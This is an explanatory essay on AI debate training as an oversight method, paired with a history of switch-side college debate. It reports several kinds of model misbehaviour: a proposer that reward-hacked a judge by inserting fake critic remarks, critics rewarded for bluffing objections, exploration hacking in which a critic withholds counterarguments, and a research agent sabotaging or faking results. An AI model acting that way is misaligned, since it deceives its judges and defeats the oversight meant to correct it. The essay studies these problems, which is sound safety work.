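# Do assigned adversarial roles produce genuine opposition in AI debate?

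## How debate training works and three ways to assign a side

Debate training is a proposed way to teach an AI system to answer questions correctly when its trainers cannot easily check the answers. Two copies of a language model argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training adjusts the model to argue more like the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* because an answer can contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice unaided. A second system, trained to look for flaws, might point it out.

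In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael gives the example of someone who asks an AI for a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who doesn't understand the science can't tell a sound report from a merely convincing one, and so can't reward the sound one. If that reader relies on a second AI to find the errors, much depends on whether it looks for real mistakes or settles for whatever persuades the reader. Designers can make the second AI oppose the first by assigning it a side, but people disagree about whether such an opponent is useful.

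### One step of training

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. One step of their training goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem. The researchers hold the correct answer but use it only to measure progress, never to set the reward.
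2. In the role of proposer, the model reasons in private and then writes out a solution with a final answer.
3. The same model, under a different prompt, plays the critic. It sees the problem and the written solution, but not the private reasoning, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Some runs add a rebuttal from the proposer.
4. A weaker model, the judge, reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
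5. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour. The critic gets 1 − r. Six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
6. The training algorithm changes the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that better-paid responses become more likely. The judge's weights never change.

For each problem, the algorithm picks one turn at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed, samples several versions of that turn, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. A critic therefore learns by comparing several critiques of the same solution, and the critiques that lose the proposer more votes become more frequent.

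In self-play training, copies of one model play each other and learn from the results. The reward here is zero-sum in effect, because one side gains exactly what the other loses. (Strictly, the rewards r and 1 − r add up to 1, but subtracting a half from each makes them add up to 0 without changing which moves are best.) Under this rule, the worst outcome for a critic is to agree with a solution that the judge then accepts. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a mixed-sum reward that moves points between the debaters when they disagree. When they agree, neither gets anything, unless both are wrong, in which case both lose points. A critic trained with this reward does better by conceding than by losing an argument.

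Having two models debate a question when someone asks it may help the judge with that question, but it leaves the models unchanged. Debate training changes the proposer, and Irving and colleagues note that the trained system can then give its answer without a debate. Proposer accuracy, how often the proposed solution is right, therefore matters most, and the judge's accuracy matters mainly as a means to it.

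Much of the published evidence nonetheless comes from debates between models that were not trained to debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call their tests a proxy, because in theory debate gives accurate supervision only after the debaters have converged in training. In an early exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions about short stories. The judge could see the stories only through the debaters' quotations.

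### Instruction, answer, reward

One problem in the DeepMind run shows what it means to assign a side. During the day, a boss puts nine letters on top of a secretary's pile one at a time, numbered in order of delivery, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

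Any of letters 1 to 7 may still be in the pile after lunch, which makes 2⁷ = 128 possible piles. The secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If letters 5 and 2 remain, for example, the possible orders are 9-5-2, 5-9-2, 5-2-9 and 5-2. In general, k leftover letters allow k + 2 orders, and adding these up over all 128 piles gives 704. An answer of 128 would be too low because it assumes that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch, which counts only one order per pile.

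A designer can assign a side by telling a model to argue it. For example, the prompt might ask the critic for the strongest evidence against the proposer's solution. If the proposer has answered 128, the critic can comply by pointing to letter 9. If the proposer has answered 704, the critic has no true objection to make, so it has to disobey, invent an objection, or follow a suggestion in one of the DeepMind prompts and direct the judge to the step that most needs checking. An instruction only sets the model's starting behavior and doesn't reward the model for obeying.

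Another way is to assign each debater an answer to defend. One gets 704 and the other gets 128, regardless of which answer each would have chosen. This guarantees that they defend different answers, but it also means that someone argues for a falsehood in every debate. It doesn't guarantee that either debater looks for flaws in the other's case. The debater assigned 128 can present its tidy argument about the piles and never examine the case for 704.

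The designer can also leave the side unstated and reward the critic only when the proposer loses votes. If the proposer answers 128, the critic wins votes with the point about letter 9. If the proposer answers 704, which is correct, a critic that honestly confirms it can expect all eight votes to go to the proposer and a reward of 0, while a made-up objection that fools a single vote gets 0.125. Over many problems, the training favours objecting. Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode the prompt.

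Most experiments combine these methods. The 2024 tests at DeepMind gave debaters an answer and an instruction but no reward, Arnesen's team gave them an answer and a reward, and the 2026 run used an instruction and a reward. So a finding about "assigned" debaters in one experiment may not apply to another.

### Four protocols

In assigned-answer debate, the experimenter gives two debaters opposite answers without letting them choose, and each argues for its answer over a fixed number of rounds.

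In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it prefers, and the other is assigned the opposite answer.

In proposer–critic debate, one debater writes its own solution, the other comments on it, and the judge rules on the solution. Designs differ on whether the critic may agree. The DeepMind run rewarded the critic only for rejections, whereas Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let it take either view in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

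In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer, the judge may ask it questions, and nobody argues against it. Researchers use it as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to the situation of anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Researchers use consultancy mostly as a baseline for debate. Many experiments assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that this makes the baseline too easy to beat, because the consultant has to defend answers it would never have given. Kenton and colleagues said much the same of their own 2024 results. Open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would give anyway, is the fairer baseline.

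### What makes opposition genuine

Opponents in a debate should disagree on substance, and the design of one recent experiment suggests that giving them different statements isn't always enough. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned one debater a true statement and the other a false one on subjects such as supersonic aircraft. They also required each debater's arguments to fit a broader stance, for instance that such aircraft never existed. They were concerned that models tuned to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing the same position in different words.

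It should also search for real flaws that bear on the answer. Two transcripts from the DeepMind run show the difference. In both, the critic disagrees with the proposer and claims to have found the single decisive error, but only the first critic has found a real one. In the first, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression and evaluated it at a point that no positive numbers can reach. The critic correctly pointed this out, and the judge rejected the solution. In the second, the proposer correctly solved a problem about logarithms in a geometric sequence, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself over a special case that the proposer had handled properly.

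The outcome should also improve. This doesn't follow from the other two, because exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out. Carro's team tested the same debater model, Claude Opus 4.5, with different judges. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Improvement isn't guaranteed in theory either, since *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that making debaters opponents can be worse for learning than having them cooperate.

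To work as a training method, debate has to improve the proposer as well as the judge. The research group Arcadia Alignment worries in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) that models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. Win rates could rise in either case, so they can't be used to distinguish greater accuracy from greater persuasiveness.

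A critic can pass these tests without being assigned to oppose. When Elasky and colleagues posted their results, a commenter objected that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary, just part of a more elaborate grader. The team accepted that their game was non-adversarial. But such a critic still supplies genuine opposition on a question if it disagrees when the answer is wrong, gives the true reason and helps the judge do better. Whether it would keep doing so under training is an open question.

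Whether the opponent means what it says is a separate question. A debater assigned 128 may not "believe" it but can still help the judge by pressing the other side to explain letter 9 properly, while a sincere critic that has mistakenly accepted 128 will let the error pass. Sincerity is also hard to observe in a model, so researchers usually substitute the answer the model gives when asked directly, outside a debate. Kenton and colleagues used this method in 2024 to decide which debater was arguing for its own choice. It establishes that the model is consistent, which is probably as much as these experiments need.

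### Three things that look like collapse

People say a debate has collapsed when it stops looking like a debate. On the letters problem, this could mean that both debaters settle on 704 because the objection to 128 was right, in which case the debate worked. Both could also settle on 128 because the argument about the piles is so neat. Or they might keep disagreeing while the critic responds to every solution, on this and every other problem, with the same complaint that a step lacks justification.

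Telling agreement on the truth from agreement on a persuasive error requires knowing the right answer. Most of the measurements come from a different kind of debate, in which several models exchange answers and revise them with no reward for winning and often no judge. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) used panels of three copies of one model and compared the majority answer before and after discussion. On one set of 200 questions the counts were:

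| | Majority right after | Majority wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right before | 146 | 6 |
| Majority wrong before | 5 | 43 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 152 correct answers to 151, although six correct answers became wrong and five wrong ones became correct. The revision rate isn't very informative either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama's panels were about four times as likely to abandon a correct majority answer.

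Shared errors can be common. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), models ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer for 469 of the 1,963 questions (23.9%) on which they at first disagreed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Models may conform, each moving toward what the others seem to think, or they may independently make the same mistakes because they are similar. It cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This is a problem for self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself. Even when models agree on the right answer, they may not all have reasoned their way to it, since *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found some models adopting the common answer without any reasoning of their own. None of these rates applies directly to debaters who lose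 reward by agreeing.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, count a "disagreement collapse" whenever a discussion begins with at least one correct answer but doesn't end with everyone correct. By that measure, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B collapsed in 86% of the discussions that began with a correct answer on a test of common sense. That figure includes pairs that still disagreed at the end, so it isn't the rate at which pairs agreed on a wrong answer.

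Reliance on one tactic, which machine-learning researchers call mode collapse, is a separate problem because it can happen without any agreement, or even without an opponent. Detecting it requires comparing a model's output across many questions. Kenton and colleagues saw a clear case in their 2026 comparison run, where the proposer faced the judge alone. The proposer learned to insert remarks in the voice of the judge or of an absent critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The answer of 128 to the letters problem comes from that run. The real judge accepted that solution, which includes a passage where the imaginary critic checks the argument and finds no flaws.

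## The view that a reward for winning is enough

The imaginary critic in that run had no incentive to find a flaw, because the proposer wrote its lines. A separate player would have one if it gained when the solution failed. On the view that a reward is enough, this incentive alone produces genuine opposition, whether or not the opponent believes what it argues.

Irving and colleagues model debate on the board game Go. Suppose AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, recommends a move. A novice can't tell whether the move is good, but can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best countermove, then for the best answer to that, and so on to the end of the game, when anyone can count the score. The other copy has no opinion about the recommended move and only looks for replies that win, but those replies will expose the move if it was bad.

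### The rules of the game

The simplest version of debate has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads all of this and picks a winner. The judge's instruction might be to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

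No rule requires the debaters to be honest, so Irving and colleagues rely on what they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. If it holds, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own) both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each looking for details that the other missed. They also hope that ordinary training can find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting debaters will be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures.

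Irving and colleagues considered and rejected a seemingly simpler scheme that rewards both debaters whenever both are honest. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the pair could get the reward by agreeing on a consistent set of lies. A zero-sum reward removes the incentive for such a deal, because whoever exposes the lie wins.

### Alaska or Bali

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on vacation. Alice, one of the debaters, says Alaska. The judge learns little from this answer alone, because there could be a better destination that nobody has mentioned. Bob takes the lead by suggesting Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then moves ahead by replying that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, but she loses that lead when Bob points out that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

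The exchange ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first move, having forgotten about the passport, and then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, not knowing about the expedited service.

Alice can't answer Bob's "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii!" Even if Hawaii is the best choice, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient objection to Alice's first answer. This rule makes sense in training because losing pushes Alice to open with Hawaii next time.

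The debate is short because it follows a single line of argument and leaves out points such as Bali's beaches and the mild Alaskan summer. A complete case for any destination would be a tree of points and counterpoints far too big for a person to read. But if both debaters are strong and each picks its most promising reply at every turn, the line of argument they follow is evidence about the ones they didn't.

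### An answer that survives every reply

In a two-move game, Alice answers question q with x, Bob replies with y, and the judge decides whether x survives. Alice can win if some answer x survives every reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where H is the judge's verdict. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob names a better one, so she can win only by naming the best.

Judges can also give scores between winning and losing, like the eight votes in the DeepMind run. If r(x, y) is the proposer's share of the votes after answer x and critique y, the proposer should pick the x that maximizes the minimum of r(x, y) over all y, which is the answer whose strongest critique takes away the fewest votes. Suppose that in the letters problem the strongest critique of 704 takes away one vote and the strongest critique of 128 takes away seven. A proposer facing the best possible critic will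 answer 704. Its choice doesn't depend on how good 128 looks before the critique, but it depends heavily on whether the critic can find the point about letter 9.

The judge can settle harder questions when the debate has more moves. Irving and colleagues show this using complexity theory, with a fast but limited computer program standing in for the human judge. Without debaters, the program can settle only the problems it can solve itself. If one debater gives it a solution, it can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the size of the question, it can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and they include perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

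Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can manage this. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice claims 26. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and because her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Say she correctly gives 15 below 50, but gives 11 from 50 to 99, where there are 10. Bob points to the upper half. Alice has to split that as well, Bob again points to the false part, and after seven splits she could be left claiming that 99 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 99 is 9 × 11. If Alice had said 25 and told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false count to point to. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a false count of the primes below a billion would be narrowed to a single number after about thirty.

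The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge has limited computing power but makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from it that debate may settle questions a weak judge couldn't settle alone.

They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When one debater argued for the true digit and another for a false one, each revealing three pixels of its choice, the judge chose the true digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels in total, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

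In those games, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it didn't have to name one and could win on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Much of the honest debater's advantage therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit. The experiment is an easy test in other ways too. The debaters searched through possible moves with full access to the judge instead of learning how to play, and they could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them.

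The lie in this experiment was assigned to test the game. In the training that Irving and colleagues propose, players choose whether to lie or be honest. They reason that if an honest player beats every liar, a player with that choice will learn to be honest.

### When both debaters give the same answer

People often miss the second rule, which lets both debaters say Hawaii. At the equilibrium that Irving and colleagues hope for, the debaters could agree all the time. The zero-sum reward doesn't penalize this, because the judge still has to pick a winner on the strength of the statements, and two equally good debaters will each win about half the time whether or not their answers differ. Agreement can therefore be the intended result of the training.

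Alice stays with Hawaii because of what would happen if she said Alaska. Chess players avoid moves because of replies that their opponents then never get to play. A critic can likewise improve a proposer's answers without ever making the objection that the proposer has learned to avoid. A low rate of visible disagreement between trained debaters is therefore weak evidence about whether the opposition is genuine. Planting a wrong answer and seeing whether the other debater attacks it would be more informative.

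This defence of agreement doesn't apply to every protocol. The DeepMind run was also zero-sum, but a critic in that run could expect no reward for agreeing with a correct solution.

### Why two advocates search more than one investigator

Economists have a separate argument for paying opponents to win, which concerns effort more than honesty. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why an organisation might hire people who each argue for one cause instead of someone impartial. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the central difficulty, which is that an employer can tie pay to the final decision much more easily than to the information behind it. An investigator paid according to the decision has little reason to look for evidence on both sides, because conflicting findings cancel out and lead to the same decision as finding nothing.

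*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) gives an early version of the model, developed with Dewatripont, that can be worked by hand. Suppose a government can favour nuclear power, favour coal, or leave its policy alone. It will favour one only if there is evidence for it and none for the other. Looking for evidence on either side costs $100 of effort and succeeds half the time. The government hires one investigator and promises $1,000 if the policy changes in either direction.

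| | Search one side | Search both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of searching | $100 | $200 |
| Chance that the policy changes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Investigator's expected gain | $400 | $300 |

Searching both sides has four equally likely results: evidence for nuclear only, for coal only, for both, or for neither. Only the one-sided results change the policy, so searching the second side doubles the work without making a change more likely. By Tirole's formulas, no combination of payments for the three possible decisions, however large, will get this investigator to search both sides.

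Now suppose the government hires two advocates and pays each $400 if its side wins. The nuclear advocate wins when it finds evidence and the coal advocate doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. Its expected pay is therefore $100, which just covers the cost of searching. The same is true of the coal advocate, so the government gets both searches for an expected $200, even if neither advocate has a view on energy.

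If evidence is harder to find, a single investigator can still be worth hiring, but at a higher price. When each search succeeds only a quarter of the time, the formulas require a prize of $800 for a change in either direction. The investigator expects to receive $300 for $200 worth of effort, while two advocates would still cost $200.

All this applies only when the reward depends on the decision. If the government could pay for evidence directly, at $200 per finding in the original example, one investigator would search both sides and advocates would be unnecessary. Debate training resembles the harder case, where evidence can't be rewarded directly, because the critic's reward usually comes from the verdict on the answer and not from a separate check on whether the flaw it reported was real. However, the economic argument gives each advocate a fixed side, which Irving and colleagues leave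 open. It supports paying someone to look for flaws in a solution, but gives less guidance on what that person should do when there aren't any.

Tirole also considers what people paid in this way will hide. A lone investigator that can suppress evidence will search both sides after all, because any evidence it finds can now earn the $1,000. But a quarter of the time it will find evidence for both sides, show only one side's, and lead the government to make a change it shouldn't. Advocates hide evidence that hurts their own case. An environment ministry may learn that pollution is expensive to curb, or an energy ministry that nuclear power will cost more than expected, and neither has any reason to pass this on. If the other side has found nothing, the government leaves its policy alone even though one of its ministries has information that would have changed it. Lone investigators thus tend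 to produce too many changes of policy and advocates too few. In debate training, the equivalent is a critic that checks a solution, finds it sound and doesn't report this.

Later work mostly supports the argument about effort. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey ran a laboratory experiment in which two adversaries could pay to gather public information to influence a decision maker. People behaved much as the theory predicted, with mistakes about 15% of the time. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) qualifies the argument by dropping the assumption that the decision maker commits in advance to paying by outcome. In its model, one expert's search can reduce another's reason to search, and a decision maker may prefer a single biased expert even when a second expert with the opposite bias is available. Debate training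 is probably closer to the original model, because the designer fixes the reward rule before training begins.

The order of moves also matters. Beniers and colleagues find that it can be cheaper to have advocates search in turn, because the employer can set the second advocate's pay based on what the first has found. If the nuclear advocate has already produced evidence, the government can offer the coal advocate $200 just for bringing the decision back to no change, which the coal advocate will manage half the time. A critic that reads a finished solution and is rewarded for refuting it is in much the same position as the coal advocate.

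### Telling a refutation from a bluff

In these models, advocates may be able to hide evidence but can't forge it. Beniers and colleagues assume this explicitly. The economist Kamenica describes a 1986 result by Milgrom and Roberts that similarly relies on verifiable messages. In that result, if someone wants the truth known, whatever it turns out to be, then all the information comes out. Tirole also assumes that the government makes the best decision it can with the information it receives, and admits that this is a strong assumption.

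A language model can write a false objection as easily as a true one. If the judge can't tell them apart, the reward for winning goes to bluffs as readily as to refutations. If the judge in the letters problem finds the point about letter 9 hard to follow, the best critique of 128 takes away only two votes, while a confident bluff against 704 takes away five. The answer whose strongest critique does the least damage is then 128, so training will teach the proposer the wrong answer even if both debaters play perfectly.

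Irving and colleagues worry about this too. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may fail to change the judge's mind, since people tend to judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion. They suggest using several judges, selecting or training better ones, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

Irving and colleagues are more hopeful about material that the judge merely doesn't understand. Suppose Alice claims that a proof thousands of pages long makes its first mistake at a particular lemma. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference that a person can check without knowing what all the words mean. Alice can't retreat to an earlier step, because she called this the *first* mistake. But Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about the procedure, and they leave it to experiments to determine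 whether people can judge such debates well enough to make honesty the winning strategy.

Even an excellent judge needs a debater to find the flaw in an argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses "obfuscated arguments", which contain a mistake that neither debater can locate with a realistic amount of computing. An honest debater may know that such an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. These arguments directly threaten the central claim because they make a lie easier to tell than to refute.

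The proposed remedy is a protocol called prover–estimator debate. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob assigns each a probability instead of having to name the one that fails. The reward is meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy, but the protocol works only if small changes in those probabilities don't alter the conclusion. If they do, it returns no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often. The protocol also has no check against an argument that uses a term in more than one sense.

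### Getting to the equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case to find out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

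The argument depends on four claims. First, training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. Second, at any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases. Third, further training during use keeps that share from growing past a set limit. Fourth, the agent is used in a setting where the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. The view that a reward for winning is enough depends mainly on the first two claims.

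Buhl and colleagues' claim about accuracy requires that the obfuscation problem be solved and that the human judgments behind the reward be free of large systematic errors. They say random errors should average out over many debates, but shared biases won't. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

To support the claim that training has reached an equilibrium, a developer can show that further training brings little improvement. This is evidence of a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help, but training may have missed a much better strategy. The main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain moves so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a critic might never use a good counterargument in order to keep people from learning about it.

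A reward can strengthen only behaviour that a model actually tries. If a critic has some reason of its own to spare the proposer, it may never make an effective critique, and there will be nothing to reward. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for the idea that motives don't matter. Self-play could make it worse, because two copies of one model may share that reason. Buhl and colleagues therefore want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get robust ones. They conclude that their overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

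Training can also miss the equilibrium without any such motive. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a debater that goes back to lying. The threat of refutation keeps an unchallenged answer honest only while an opponent can still refute lies. Near the equilibrium, a debater rewarded only for winning also has reason to gamble when it is behind, as Go players do when they start a large fight late in a losing game, and a misleading argument may be its best gamble. A judge who awards graded scores can reduce this incentive but must make finer judgments.

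One check that Buhl and colleagues propose comes close to testing "every reply y fails" directly. The developer freezes Alice and keeps training Bob against her. If Bob soon starts winning much more often, the original training missed good replies. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that her answers hold up, provided Bob isn't holding back as well.

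## The quarrel over debating both sides in American colleges

Tirole's advocates can do their job without having a view on energy, and AlphaZero can refute moves without needing beliefs about them. American educators have disagreed for more than a century about whether students can argue for a side they may not believe in without harming themselves or misleading their listeners. The quarrel is mostly about switch-side debate, in which the same students argue for a resolution in some rounds and against it in others.

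### How tournaments came to assign sides

A resolution is a short statement that teams debate, usually a proposal for government action. *Talking At Cross Purposes* (2006) describes a traditional form of policy debate in which the debate community spends months drafting a new resolution each year, and students research the consequences of accepting or rejecting it. The tournaments in the J.W. Patterson Foundation's *2020 Debate 101* (2020), a handbook for school debaters, have four to eight rounds, and teams switch sides during the tournament. In college debate, according to Greene and Hicks's *Debating Conviction*, each team also argues for the resolution as often as against it in the preliminary rounds. In a six-round tournament on the 2020 school resolution, which called for federal reform of criminal justice, a team would propose a reform three times and attack other teams' reforms three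 times.

College debates once drew large, partisan audiences, and speakers won by persuading them. In the early twentieth century, colleges hired debate coaches, national societies standardised the topics, and tournaments replaced the audience with a single expert judge. The judge cared less about who was right than about whether a team's case could withstand attack.

Having every team argue both sides also made tournaments easier to schedule. Some tournaments let each team argue only one side, so a college would send four debaters, two for the resolution and two against. Greene and Hicks note that this ran efficiently only if equal numbers of teams took each side. If 25 of 40 teams want to argue for the resolution, only 15 debates can run at once, and ten teams sit idle. If every team will argue either side, all 40 can debate. Switching is also fairer when one side is easier to argue, because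 every team gets the easier side equally often.

When each team in a tournament argues both sides of a question, the stronger side doesn't give any team an overall advantage, so the results measure the teams. In 1910, an editorial writer at The Harvard Crimson congratulated Harvard's debaters on winning from both sides of the same question, but complained of being left "in doubt as to whether an income tax is right or wrong".

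### The China topic

The college resolution for 1954–55 was that the United States should extend diplomatic recognition to the Communist government of China. American policy was firmly against this. The season began a few months after the Army–McCarthy hearings, and Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for Communists had made many people afraid of being taken for one.

The military academies at West Point and Annapolis refused to let their students debate the topic. *'See It Now' May Picture Winstead* (1954), in Wake Forest College's student newspaper, Old Gold & Black, gives their reasons. The Army didn't want cadets debating a controversial subject on which national policy was already settled, and West Point suggested farm subsidies instead. The Navy objected that a student would have to argue the affirmative, which it equated with upholding the Communist party line. It also feared that the debates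 would give the Communists propaganda.

Four state teachers' colleges in Nebraska also banned the topic. Herbert Cushing, president of the college at Kearney, told Time that students should not "spend half their time arguing the Communist side", which the switch-side rule would have required them to do.

Roanoke College in Virginia was reportedly willing to argue the negative but not the affirmative. Its coach thought the affirmative was dangerous for students, and he had some reason to. When a Duke University debater asked a congressman for material on the topic, the congressman advised against defending recognition because "quotations from your statements may embarrass you for the rest of your life". He also asked which faculty member was responsible for the team.

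Other colleges defended the debates as free speech. Princeton's debaters sent telegrams comparing the bans to the methods of the Kremlin. Dartmouth's debaters turned down the Naval Academy's proposal of a different topic. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The College* (1954) reports that they thought accepting would tacitly approve a rule that gave midshipmen less freedom of speech than other citizens. Harvard's president called the academies' restriction "regrettable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Pusey Assails Ban on Red China* (1954), and the Crimson's *Debating Danger* described the refusals as "an actual freezing of thought".

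A reporter asked President Eisenhower about the ban on 23 November. In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1954) said he would trust the cadets' judgment and let them argue the point as strongly as they wanted. As a former cadet, he also thought it might be hard to get some of them to argue certain points. *Time* reported at the end of that week that the academies' ban still stood. The president of the Speech Association of America and the committee in charge of the topic refused to change the topic.

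These replies defend a student's right to argue for recognition, but they don't explain why a student who opposes it should have to. Greene and Hicks say that this second question became prominent only after the dispute over China, though the refusals had already shown why it mattered. If students could have chosen their side, a nervous college could have entered teams only against recognition. Under the switch-side rule, every competing team had to spend half its rounds on a case that its members, their college or their congressman might find intolerable.

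### Is it honest?

Richard Murphy, a teacher of speech, took up the second question in his January 1957 article "The Ethics of Debating Both Sides". He argued that debate is a form of public speaking and that, in words Greene and Hicks quote, a "public statement is a public commitment". He therefore thought people should study and discuss a question until they know where they stand, and only then defend that position in public. A tournament that requires entrants to argue both sides makes them violate this principle.

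Murphy's rule protects listeners' ability to treat a speaker's belief as evidence. People who can't check a speaker's figures can still give some weight to the fact that the speaker has studied the subject and believes the conclusion. If speakers learn to argue equally well for anything, their apparent belief stops being evidence, and listeners have reason to discount sincere speakers too.

Nicholas Cripe replied the same year in "Debating Both Sides in Tournaments Is Ethical", and George Dell followed in 1958 with "In Defense of Debating Both Sides". According to Greene and Hicks, the defenders' main answer was that a tournament is a teaching laboratory where students try out arguments and beliefs, not a public platform. Douglas Ehninger, another defender, later developed a related idea with Wayne Brockriede in their textbook *Decision by Debate* (1963). They treated debate as a cooperative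 way of reaching a decision, with two sides testing rival positions and leaving the verdict to someone else.

The laboratory answer seems right for the people in the room. They all know that the schedule determined who would argue for recognition, so they learn nothing false about what the speaker believes. The answer works less well for people outside the room, as the congressman's warning shows. A newspaper reader who sees a student's speech quoted may not know that the student argued the opposite an hour later. Even if studies found that outsiders make this mistake, whether speakers are responsible for it would still be a moral question.

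The answer excuses a debater only for appearing to believe the conclusion. A judge who knows that scheduling decided the debater's side can disregard that appearance, but still has to rely on the evidence. A debater who invents a statistic or misquotes a source still deceives the judge, and none of these arguments makes that acceptable.

### What happens to conviction?

Theodore Roosevelt had made a different complaint, which would stand even if every listener understood the rules. In *An Autobiography* (1913), he regretted never having studied public speaking at Harvard but was glad he had not taken part in its debates. He accepted that lawyers must argue for whichever side hires them, but on political and social questions he wanted colleges to produce young men with "ardent convictions on the side of the right". He thought contests with arbitrarily assigned sides did the reverse, because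 they taught students to talk glibly and to feel that their convictions had nothing to do with their arguments.

Roosevelt had never debated, so he was not describing the practice's effect on himself. His memory of an assigned essay is closer to first-hand evidence, though he was assigned a subject rather than a side. He worked "drearily" on the Gracchi, two Roman reformers, because a professor made him, and got nowhere. While still a student, he also wrote chapters of a book on the naval war of 1812, which he cared about. This suggests a worry about effort as well as character. A student with no interest in a position may not look very hard for the best arguments for it, although the prize for winning is supposed to supply that interest.

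Other critics objected to debating for a prize. In *The Counterfeit Presentment*, Llano recounts that William Hawley Davis, a professor at Bowdoin College, wrote in 1916 that treating debate as a game made it "a monstrous affair" and spoiled its value as civic education. That approach prevailed anyway. Snider, a University of Vermont professor who defended it, thought most American teams and judges had come to use it, whether they knew it or not.

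One reply to Roosevelt is that students should form their convictions through debating, not beforehand. Star Muir defended switch-side debate along these lines in 1993, arguing that a firm moral commitment comes from examining several perspectives. In "Against Dogmatism" (2008), Casey Harrigan likewise argued that the practice protects against settling on a belief before considering the alternatives.

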